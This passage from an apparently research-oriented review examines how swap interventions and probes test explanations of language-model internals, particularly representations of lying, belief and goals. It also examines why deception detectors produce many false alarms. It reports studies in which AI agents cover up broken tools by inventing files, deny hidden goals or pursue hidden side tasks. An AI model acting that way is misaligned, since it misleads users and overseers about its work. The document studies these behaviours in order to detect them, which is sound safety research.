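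These trained networks get their weights from gradient descent, as ordinary models do, but the experimenter chose their algorithm. They are small, and Mueller and colleagues note that their tasks are simple because people have to write the circuits by hand. Training that stops everything outside the circuit from affecting the output probably also removes the backup heads and competing pathways that make GPT-2 small hard to study. A method's failure on such a network is therefore stronger evidence against it than success would be for it.

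### Broken explanations of simulated systems

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty measures of explanation quality on ten systems with explanations that experts agree on. The systems included a gas of colliding particles, predators and prey, a gene network, a computer chip from the 1970s and a Tracr transformer. The researchers deliberately broke the explanations and checked which measures distinguished the good ones from the broken ones. Measures that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states were unreliable. Measures based on causal abstraction did best.

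Méloux and colleagues propose a new one, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE):

CAE = average of distance(high-level prediction, translated result in the real system)

The measure is averaged over many interventions, and 0 means perfect agreement. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also counts as an error any effect of disturbing the unmapped parts, which are irrelevant according to the explanation. Six small experiments test what this adds, each built around a flaw that ordinary observation can't reveal.

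| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | CAE, unmapped parts left alone | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Leaves out a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Claims a link that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is wrong only about a state that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
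| Denies a link that does exist | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The backup path shows why the unmapped parts matter. According to the explanation, the output *y* always equals *m*. In the real system, *y* is true if *m* is true or if exactly one of two other variables, *a* and *b*, is true. Normally *a* and *b* are equal, so the backup path has no effect and every swap of *m* gives the predicted result. But changing *a* alone makes *y* true even when *m* is false.

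IIA detected two of the six flaws, but the version in this benchmark doesn't seem to match a swap between real inputs. In the last experiment, the system computes *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5, but according to the explanation, *y* = 3*x* + 2 regardless of *m*. If the base is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 4, copying *m* = 9 into the base run gives *y* = 14, while the explanation predicts 5, so an ordinary swap would detect this flaw. In the experiment with the unreachable state, *m* is always 0 or 2 on real inputs and the explanation is wrong only when *m* is 1. No swap between real inputs can set *m* to 1, yet the benchmark's IIA detected the flaw. Ordinary swaps would probably also detect two of the six flaws, but not the same two.

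Whether IIA fails on the wrong intermediate value is also debatable. The system computes *m* = 2*x* and then adds 3. The explanation computes *m* = 3*x*, multiplies it by two thirds, and then adds 3. If a value map may multiply by 1.5, these are the same variable in different units, and IIA correctly accepts the explanation. CAE rejects it because the experimenters fixed the value map beforehand.

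The two flaws in unmapped parts are the best argument for CAE, since swapping the mapped variables cannot reveal them. But the evidence is narrow, because only two of the ten main systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any unmapped parts. The extra test does nothing for the other eight. The test also replaces unmapped values with random noise, which can push a system into states it never normally reaches. Méloux and colleagues saw this in the experiment with the unreachable state, where the noise raised the error of the correct explanation too. Most of a language model is unmapped, and adding noise to all of it could break the model whether or not the explanation is right. Taking the unmapped values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, would disrupt the model less.

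CAE also does not solve the problem of overly flexible maps. It scores a map that someone supplies, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass. The only neural network among their ten systems is the compiled transformer, so nobody yet knows how well CAE would work on a trained language model.

About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations, but rare errors require more. Méloux and colleagues measured this by compiling transformers that rank the numbers in a list and testing an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of ℓ numbers, this has probability 1/ℓ. Detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions, and this number depended on how rare the error was, not on how complex the transformer was.

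## Swap tests applied to lying, beliefs and goals

Most variables in the experiments so far, such as a carry digit or the position of a name, are easy to define. A language model's intent to lie is harder to isolate because it usually changes together with the instruction in the prompt and the model's answer. A small high-level model of lying shows which swaps can separate these three.

### A belief, an intent and a rule

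The high-level model has two variables. B is what the language model believes the answer to a yes-or-no question to be, and I is its intent, which is either honest or lying. The rule is

answer = B if I is honest, and the opposite of B if I is lying

In this example, a language model knows the answers to "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Rome in Spain?". The base is the Paris question with an instruction to be honest, so the model answers "yes" without a swap. The table shows its answer after a swap from each of three sources.

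| What the site holds | Source: Paris, instruction to lie (answers "no") | Source: Rome, instruction to lie (answers "yes") | Source: Rome, instruction to be honest (answers "no") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | yes | yes | yes |
| Intent | no | no | yes |
| Belief | yes | no | no |
| Answer | no | yes | no |

The Rome question with an instruction to lie is the most useful source. Without a swap, the language model answers "yes" in both runs, but copying the intent should produce "no", because the model then lies about Paris. If the site holds the source's answer, the swap leaves "yes" in place. Swapping a site that holds the belief also produces "no", so the experimenter needs the Paris source as well, where the belief is the same in both runs. Together, these two sources give a different pair of answers for every row of the table.

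If the base and source prompts always contain the same question, an experimenter can't tell a site that holds the intent from one that holds only the answer. An answer-only site would have an IIA of 100% when tested as the intent. Over all 16 ordered pairs of the four prompts, its IIA is 50%, the same as for a site that holds the belief or nothing relevant.

Other variables that go along with intent need other sources:

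- **The answer word.** A site that holds both B and I also reproduces the source's answer. If the source asks for "true" or "false" and the base for "yes" or "no", copying the word itself would give an answer in the wrong format.
- **The truth.** Belief and truth differ only on questions that the language model gets wrong, so some of the questions have to be of this kind.
- **The instruction.** Useful sources are runs in which the model lies for a reward although nobody told it to, and runs in which it answers truthfully despite an instruction to lie.
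- **Reversal.** In a game where everyone knows that "yes" means "no", the rule is the same as for lying, but the answers deceive nobody. If states from the game make an honest run answer falsely just as often as states from a lie do, the site probably holds "reverse the answer" and nothing specific to deceit.

### Copying honest states into lying runs

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to be honest or to lie about whether simple statements were true. They used only statements that a smaller model had classified correctly with a probability above 85%, so that wrong answers would be lies and not mistakes. As a result, belief and truth almost never differ in their data.

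The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying ones, at the last 25 token positions. Copying every head in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the copying on 50 statements about science with one head left out at a time, and found 46 heads that made the result worse when left out. Copying only these 46 gave 83% correct on the full set of science statements, compared with 96% for the honest prompt alone.

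The setup implies that both runs contained the same statement. If so, every swap is like using the Paris question twice. The belief was the same in both runs, so the result rules out heads that carry only the belief, but the heads could carry the intent, the answer or both. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found a signal for truth, for intent or for the answer tokens. Taking the source state from a statement with the opposite truth value would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

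Some evidence suggests that the heads don't simply deliver a finished answer. Copying them only at the final position, where the model produces its answer, raised accuracy from 4% to 9%, while copying them at the last 15 positions raised it to 70%. But the heads could still have written the answer at one of those earlier positions.

Copying lying states into honest runs gave less consistent results. With the prompt used to select the heads, accuracy on the science statements fell from 96% to 20%. With a prompt to answer "in a deceptive manner", it fell only to 71%, although accuracy was 8% when the model was given that prompt directly. So the 46 heads don't account for the full effect of every instruction to lie.

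One prompt in the study could have separated lying from reversal. It asks for "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true, without mentioning lies. But the model mostly failed to follow it and still answered 81% to 91% of the science statements correctly.

### Averaging out the answer

Averaging over many statements is another way to keep the source's answer out of the copied state. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 20 different instructions to lie. They averaged the outputs of its attention heads over lying runs and put the averages into honest runs. If an average covers true and false statements equally, it can't carry the answer to any one of them. A handful of heads, the strongest in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the shift towards the false answer, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no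 effect.

This points towards intent, or at least towards something that all the lying runs share. But inserting an average also removes what the head would have contributed about the base statement, which could shrink the right answer's lead without making the model lie. Yang and colleagues measured the change in the logit difference, so a partial shift could come from either effect or both. Inserting averages from honest runs would show how much of the shift comes from removing the head's usual contribution.

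Yang and colleagues mainly study how the representation of truth changes from layer to layer. For each layer, they subtracted the average state on false statements from the average state on true ones, once with honest prompts and once with lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers and nearly opposite in the late ones. The patched heads that shifted the answer also rotated the direction in the honest runs. Yang and colleagues infer that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, but don't claim that one produces the other.

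The belief-and-intent model suggests a simple reason for the rotation. If late states mostly hold the answer, true statements go with "True" in honest runs and "False" in lying runs, so the two directions must be opposite. The same should happen in any task that reverses answers. Yang and colleagues did find a rotation when they asked the model whether an object was on the left or the right from the point of view of someone sitting across the table. That task involves no lying, so the rotation isn't specific to deceit.

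The measure of rotation also has a problem. Yang and colleagues shuffled the true and false labels to estimate how much rotation chance would produce. The rotation was clearly above chance for lying and for the left-right task, but not for agreement with a user's false opinion (*p* = 0.63). It was also above chance for hallucination (*p* = 0.0003), which they had included as a case where no rotation should occur.

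Another analysis in the paper helps distinguish whether a direction represents the instruction to lie or the intent to lie. Sometimes the model was instructed to lie but answered truthfully. These failed lies looked like successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts, but like honest answers along another direction, which separates successful from failed lies. A researcher who only compares honest and lying prompts may therefore find a representation of the instruction, which is present whether or not the model lies. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests a useful swap test, with a failed lie as the source and an honest run as the base. Copying the instruction should tend to produce a lie, and copying the intent should not.

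### Removing the heads that lying needs

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied the same Llama model by setting components to zero instead of swapping them. They asked questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia, and told the model to lie. Their results suggest an order of events at the formatting tokens that come between the question and the answer:

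1. Around layer 10, these tokens collect information about the subject of the question.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect information from the words that ask for a lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token reads the result.

This fits an account in which the model combines a belief and an intent before it answers, and the layers match fairly well with those Yang and colleagues found. Huan and colleagues then searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the rate at which the model gives wrong answers by mistake.

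However, zeroing those heads doesn't show what they carry. The model would stop lying if it lost the instruction, the ability to reverse a belief, or the ability to think of a plausible false answer. The experiment also can't be run in reverse, because zeroing heads in an honest run doesn't supply an intent to lie.

Huan and colleagues also steered the model by adding a direction computed from pairs of honest and lying prompts. When the model was told to lie, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%. This is useful for controlling the model, but the paired prompts differ in their instructions, so the direction probably reflects the instruction to lie as well as the intent to lie.

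A proper swap would suit questions like these. Suppose that in the base run the model honestly names the capital of France, and in the source run it lies that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Copying the intent to lie from the source into the base should produce a false capital of France, perhaps "Lyon", while copying the answer should produce "Sydney". The experimenter would have to record which false answer the model gives, because both are wrong for France.

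### The circuit shared by lying and agreement

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asks whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has detected the mistake. In one task, the prompt presents a trivia answer as the user's belief and asks whether it is correct. In the other, the prompt asks whether a statement containing a trivia answer is true or false. For each task, Pandey copied the output of one attention head at a time from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one, which gave a map of how much each head mattered. The table compares the two maps.

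| Model | Correlation between the two maps | Heads in both top-15 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.93 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 3 |

In the belief-and-intent model, these swaps change B but not whatever determines whether the language model follows its belief or defers to the user. The maps are therefore evidence that some of the same heads respond in both tasks to whether a claim is right, most clearly in the two smaller models. But the correct response changes along with the claim, so a head that helps produce "yes" or "true" would also appear in both maps. A similar map for yes-or-no questions unrelated to truth would show how much of the correlation comes from such heads.

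Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and does not claim to have found an intent. A third task in the paper explicitly instructs the model to lie, but the prompt supplies the wrong answer to assert. The model can comply by copying that answer, without using any belief. The matching honest prompt contains no answer, so the pair differs in the instruction, the answer and the words available to copy.

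Removing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions only went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The result is evidence against the idea that the same heads supply the belief in both tasks, because accuracy on the true-or-false questions should then have fallen too. But other heads may compensate when the question is simply factual.

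The effect also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, the same as guessing, so it can't show that the model's knowledge survived.

A control with film reviews suggests that part of the overlap comes from judging statements in general. Pandey took the 100 sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that responded most to each task. Agreement and factual lying shared 41 features, but agreement also shared 24 with classifying reviews as positive or negative, where chance would give fewer than one.

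### Predicting deception without a mechanism

All of these experiments begin with a prompt that asks for a lie, suggests one or pressures the model to agree. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead studies deception that nobody requested. When its agent, built on Qwen3-14B, met an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file, it either reported the problem or covered it up, for example by inventing the file.

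They averaged the agent's internal states over the steps before it committed to an action, and trained a detector on these averages to predict what the agent would do. The detector ranked a deceptive run above an honest one about 89% of the time. When the detector flagged a run, they added the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to the agent's state at every layer. This turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs into honest ones.

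This is closer to the behaviour that worries people than an instruction to lie about Paris, but it doesn't identify a variable. An agent that hasn't registered that the download failed will also report success, and in that case the honest and deceptive runs differ in what the agent believes. They might also differ in how cautious the agent is or how many alternatives it has tried. Adding a direction that contains all of these differences could make the agent more honest through any of them.

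A swap test would need two runs in which the agent notices the same failure but reports it in only one. Copying the intent from the cover-up run into the honest run should make the agent conceal the failure in the honest run's task. If the agent instead describes the invented file from the cover-up run, the copy has carried over the content of the lie. Such pairs are harder to build than pairs of short prompts, because two long runs rarely have matching tokens at matching positions.

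### Beliefs of characters in a story

The most complete swap test of a belief so far concerns the beliefs of characters in a story, not the model's own. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. In a shortened version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

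They proposed an explicit high-level model for Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

1. Number the characters, the containers and the drinks by the order in which they appear.
2. Store with each drink the numbers of its character and its container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, find the drink stored with their numbers and retrieve that drink's own number, which is 2.
4. Use this number to fetch the word "coffee".

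The source reverses the order and changes the drinks, so that Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question stays the same, and the answer is now "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the whole state at the last token before the answer into the base. If that state holds the drink's number, the base should answer "beer", its own first drink. If it holds the word itself, the base should answer "tea".

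Both predictions came true, at different depths. Copying between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", and copying after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 test cases. Neither run answers "beer" without the swap, just as neither run in the intent swap tells the lie about Paris without it. The 80 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3.7% on stories of this kind that the model answers correctly.

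The earlier steps needed more complicated swaps. To test where the model first stores the numbers of characters and containers, Prakash and colleagues copied the states at those words while holding the states at the drinks fixed. If they hadn't held the drink states fixed, the swap would have changed both the stored numbers and the numbers used to look them up, so the two would still have matched. With the drink states fixed, the answer switched to the other drink when they copied states between layers 20 and 34.

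Prakash and colleagues found a similar matching problem when a sentence said that one character could see the other. Changing "cannot observe" to "can observe" changes the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Copying the states of that sentence produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and copying the states of the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. In between, only copying both together worked. They explain this with a tag that the model stores in both places and has to match, much like the AND circuit in which copying one component does nothing.

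These swaps separate the order number from the drink very well, but it is less clear whether they show a representation of belief. When neither character sees the other, what Carla believes about her cup is what she put into it, so the same lookup would answer "What did Carla pour?" Belief matters when the model has to work out what a character could have seen, and the evidence for that case is less specific. Prakash and colleagues say that stories with two characters can't determine exactly what information the visibility tag retrieves.

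### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent learned by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of the game. For each square of the board, simple probes could read from the agent's internal state which direction it would next enter from and which way it would next push a box off the square, if at all.

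To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's state at the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction leading along it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

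| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better, even though results for the random vectors varied a lot between runs. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probes read from the agent also changed to the long route. This is good evidence that the vectors affect planning, but a swap would give stronger evidence about what they mean. Adding the "never" vector might make the squares seem blocked, and a planning agent would then also take the long route.

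The intervention also changed only the plan, and the agent's goal was still to get every box onto a target.

### Why goals are harder to test

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made a more direct attempt to find a goal. In training, the network they studied had always found cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When other researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

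Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, each a grid of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else that affects the move.

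These percentages are not IIA scores, because a changed move isn't necessarily the right move for the new position. Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the network towards the matching place in the maze. But moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit to the channels, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also finds cheese through mechanisms they did not identify.

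They describe the channels as representing a goal, but in the terms of the lying model, the position of the cheese is closer to a belief. A goal variable would decide between "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and copying it should send the network to the cheese or the corner of the base maze. Their closest test of such a variable subtracted the difference between states with and without cheese. This made the network go to the cheese less, often as if the maze had none, but adding the difference didn't make it go there more. A direction for the corner had an effect when added but not when subtracted. If these directions controlled a single switch between two goals, adding and subtracting should have had opposite effects.

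Even a successful swap in one maze would be weak evidence that the copied state holds a goal. Suppose the path to the cheese goes left, the path to the corner goes right, and the copied state makes the network turn right. The state might hold the goal of reaching the corner, or just the move "right". Testing it in a second maze, where the corner is to the left, would distinguish the two. That test would not rule out the goal "avoid the cheese", because doing so requires a maze with a third path. A goal affects behaviour in many situations, and in each of them some simpler variable may predict the same action.

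The same problem arises when a language model lies to achieve something. In one of the prompts Yang and colleagues used, the model plays a T-shirt seller who earns a reward for each sale. Suppose that in the source run such a seller answers "yes", and in the base run an honest assistant is talking to a customer who wants cotton. The table shows what effect copying different variables from the source into the base should have.

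| What the site holds | Cotton shirt, "Is it cotton?" | Polyester shirt, "Is it cotton?" | Polyester shirt, "Is it polyester?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | yes | no | yes |
| Intent to lie | no | yes | no |
| Goal of selling the shirt | yes | yes | no |
| The source's answer | yes | yes | yes |

The obvious experiment, asking whether the polyester shirt is cotton, can't distinguish between intent, goal and answer, because all three predict the same lie. Using the cotton shirt distinguishes the goal from the intent, because a seller has no reason to lie when the truth sells the shirt. Asking whether the shirt is polyester distinguishes the goal from the answer.

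Three situations are still not enough, because a goal of pleasing the customer would give the same answers as the goal of selling. The experimenter can separate the two goals with a customer who would be happier to hear that the shirt is unsuitable, perhaps because they want an excuse not to buy it. The serious alternatives to a goal are related to it, so adding situations helps only if the experimenter chooses ones in which those alternatives call for different actions. Unrelated variables are easier to rule out, because with two possible answers, such a variable would predict ten independent situations correctly only about once in a thousand times.

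## How far a passed test should raise confidence

A passed swap test is strong evidence for an explanation only if false explanations would seldom pass the same test. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing if true ÷ chance of passing if false)

Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 10% chance of being true before the test, which is odds of 1 to 9. An explanation passes if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is above a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose also that true explanations pass 90% of the time. The table shows how the explanation's probability after a pass depends on how often false explanations pass.

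| Chance that a false explanation passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the researcher learns nothing, however high the score. The most flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained are close to this case, because they reached 100% IIA in models with random weights.

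Controls give only a partial estimate of how often false explanations pass, the chance in the first column. Suppose untrained networks pass 2% of the time. If all false explanations passed at that rate, a pass would raise confidence to 83%. But suppose that, if the explanation is false, there is a 50% chance that a close rival is true, for example that the site holds the instruction to lie rather than the intent. If this rival passes 90% of the time, false explanations pass 46% of the time on average, and a pass raises confidence to only 18%. The same score should therefore raise confidence less for deception, which has many close rivals, than for a carry digit, which has few.

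### Searching many sites

A search gives a false explanation many chances to pass. If *m* independent tests each have a false pass rate of α, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of 20 tests at a 5% significance level, where the chance of at least one false positive exceeds 64%. With 50 sites tested at the same level, the chance is 92%. If a researcher starts with 10% confidence that one of the 50 sites holds the variable, finding at least one site that passes raises that confidence only to about 11%.

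*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the effect on a BERT with random weights. The test correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. The paper deliberately omits the usual correction and notes that these correlations would probably not survive it.

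One correction is to demand a false pass rate of 0.1% per site, which keeps the chance of at least one false pass among all 50 below 5%. But measuring a rate that low takes about a thousand null networks. It takes less computation to repeat the whole search on each of 20 null networks and compare the best scores there with the best score in the real model. This also accounts for dependence between sites. Neighbouring layers have similar states and tend to pass or fail together, so with a 5% false pass rate per layer, the true chance of a false pass among 50 layers is between 5% and 92%, and we can't calculate it from the formula alone.

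Testing the chosen site on new input pairs also protects against a site that passed by luck, but a site that holds a correlate of the variable will pass on the new pairs too.

### Several tests on the same prompts

In the 10% row of the table, two passes would multiply the odds by 81 and raise confidence to 90%, but only if the tests are independent. Tests that share their prompts usually aren't. Suppose every lying run contains an instruction to lie, and the explanation is false because the site holds that instruction. The swap will probably still pass with a new random seed, a new sample of pairs or another output measure. If a false explanation that has passed once passes again 80% of the time, and a true one 90% of the time, the second pass raises confidence only from 50% to 53%. A test on prompts where the model lies without an instruction could raise it much more, because this false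 explanation would probably fail.

Some evidence suggests that prompts matter this much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes for deception and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, explains 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. The study tests probes, not swaps, but swap experiments on lying use the same kind of prompts.

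### Three claims behind one result

A report that a swap has found "the deception variable" combines three claims, and a pass doesn't support them equally.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The site can drive the behaviour | Swaps on new pairs where the answer should change | Most labels stay the same, so doing nothing scores well |
| The model normally uses the site | Whole-state copying also works, and removing the site's contribution changes behaviour | The swap activates a dormant pathway |
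| The variable is deception or a goal | Inputs where the variable and its correlates predict different answers | The site holds the instruction or the answer |

Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the site can drive the behaviour, 70% sure that the model normally uses the site if it can, and 50% sure that the site represents deception if both of these hold. The researcher should be only about 32% sure of all three. More swaps of the same kind could raise the 90% to nearly 100%, but confidence in all three would still be only about 35%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as a separate type of error, in which a researcher measures a different quantity from the one the claim is about.

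*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how a probe can learn a correlate of a variable instead of the variable itself. Researchers often train truth probes on prompts where the model should answer truthfully, so the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, and the probe may have learned either. Some of these probes scored below chance on deceptive prompts. A probe for the answer the task calls for would do the same, because deceptive prompts call for a false answer, so the low scores alone don't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

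### Detecting deception in a single run

A passed swap test doesn't show whether a particular run is deceptive, which is what someone monitoring a model wants to know. The same rule applies to that question, with the frequency of deception as the starting point. Suppose one run in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of deceptive runs (its recall) and 1% of honest ones (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 runs, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive runs and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

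In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported similar performance for linear probes trained on honest and deceptive prompts, with recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the alarm threshold using individual tokens, even though the detector scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

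Newer probes use more data and read more of the model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false, and tested them on agents with a hidden side task. The best probe ranked a step that served the side task above an innocent step 98.7% of the time. The innocent steps included earlier ones from the same runs, so a probe that merely recognised the hidden instruction should have done worse. In another test, where a model denied having a hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

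In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect false reports by agents that handle email, shopping and similar tasks. The probe ranked a run with a false report above one without 97.9% of the time. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 runs with false reports. The ranking score averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the probe misses most false reports at the strict thresholds needed to monitor for rare events.

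| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms if 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as reported | 96% | 1% | 8.8% |
| The same, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 6.8% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, one hidden goal | 94% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false reports | 18.9% | 1% per turn | Under 2% |

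The last row is optimistic because the runs in this benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest runs would trigger at least one. The same arithmetic applies to the search over sites.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how often the model deceives. On a test set that is half deceptive, like the one Li and colleagues used for their agent, 99% of the illustrative detector's alarms would be correct. Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure, for example with an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file, and had a language model judge their reports. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 for Claude Opus 5, whose true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. These tests aim to provoke deception, so the rates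 in ordinary use are probably lower.

A detector can still be worth running if 9% of its alarms are correct. Reviewers who read the 1,094 flagged runs instead of all 100,000 would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a single alarm wouldn't justify concluding that a particular run was deceptive.

### Why the true labels are hard to get

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which runs are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack reliably labeled examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

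An apparent lie may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her, just as an opossum may play dead without thinking about what its predator believes. To show that the behaviour is strategic, researchers would have to check whether it changes with what the other party believes.

Roleplay is another difficulty. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its posture and gaze in its answers, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like the benchmark's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

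A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, it wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

Swap experiments on deception have these problems too. The experimenter has to decide which source runs contain an intent to deceive in order to compute the counterfactual labels. If some of the runs counted as deceptive are really reflexes or roleplay, even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may be evidence for a variable other than intent to deceive.

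Researchers can choose a target that is easier to check than intent to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model believes to be false, and Zhang and colleagues look for reports that mislead the user about what the agent saw or did. Neither is enough to show intent to deceive, and the first still requires knowing what the model believes.

Cooney and colleagues tried to establish what a model believes by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. They kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that some method can catch. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, and one of these did best.

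Wrong labels also limit what anyone can measure. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in one existing lie-detection dataset, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate an error rate of only 0.74% in their training data. But if that share of the "honest" runs in a test set were really lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%, almost eight times the false-alarm rate at which half the alarms in the example above would be right.

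### Whether a detector needs a causal variable

A detector only has to find something that goes along with deception. The *AgentDecept* probe was tested on runs produced by Gemini models, but it read the internal states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. Those states can't have caused the deception, yet the probe could use them to rank the runs well. Smith and colleagues likewise note that a useful signal could be a "side product" of deception. Cooney and colleagues think that a detector of general misbehaviour could still help as one auditing tool among several, but that confident claims about what a model believes would need far more reliable evidence.

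Nyoma's *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that seems useful for detecting lies but not for steering the model. Probes trained on one family of models detected instructed lies in two others, with an average ranking score of 0.933. Adding the direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored truthful answers in eight more. The study is small, and failed steering doesn't prove that the direction has no causal role. Nyoma also warns that some of the probe results may reflect the roleplay template that the lying prompts share.

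The argument for using a causal variable is that features correlated with deception in one situation can stop being correlated with it in another. If the model's deception depends on a certain variable, that variable should still be present when the topic, the wording or the motive changes.

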